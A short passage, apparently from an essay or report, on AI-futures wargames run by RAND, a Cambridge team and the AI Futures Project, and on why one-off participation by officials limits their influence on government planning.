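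Designers learn from players fairly well. RAND adjusted its scenario between runs, the Cambridge team simplified its game as it learned what players struggled with, and the AI Futures Project has tried new starting positions. Little is known about how the games affect ministries' own plans. One obstacle to such influence is that RAND recruits different people for each run. This gives its researchers the wider range of opinions they want, but it also keeps a trading zone from forming, because a deputy secretary who plays for two hours and never returns has little time to learn the forecasters' terms or teach them his own.
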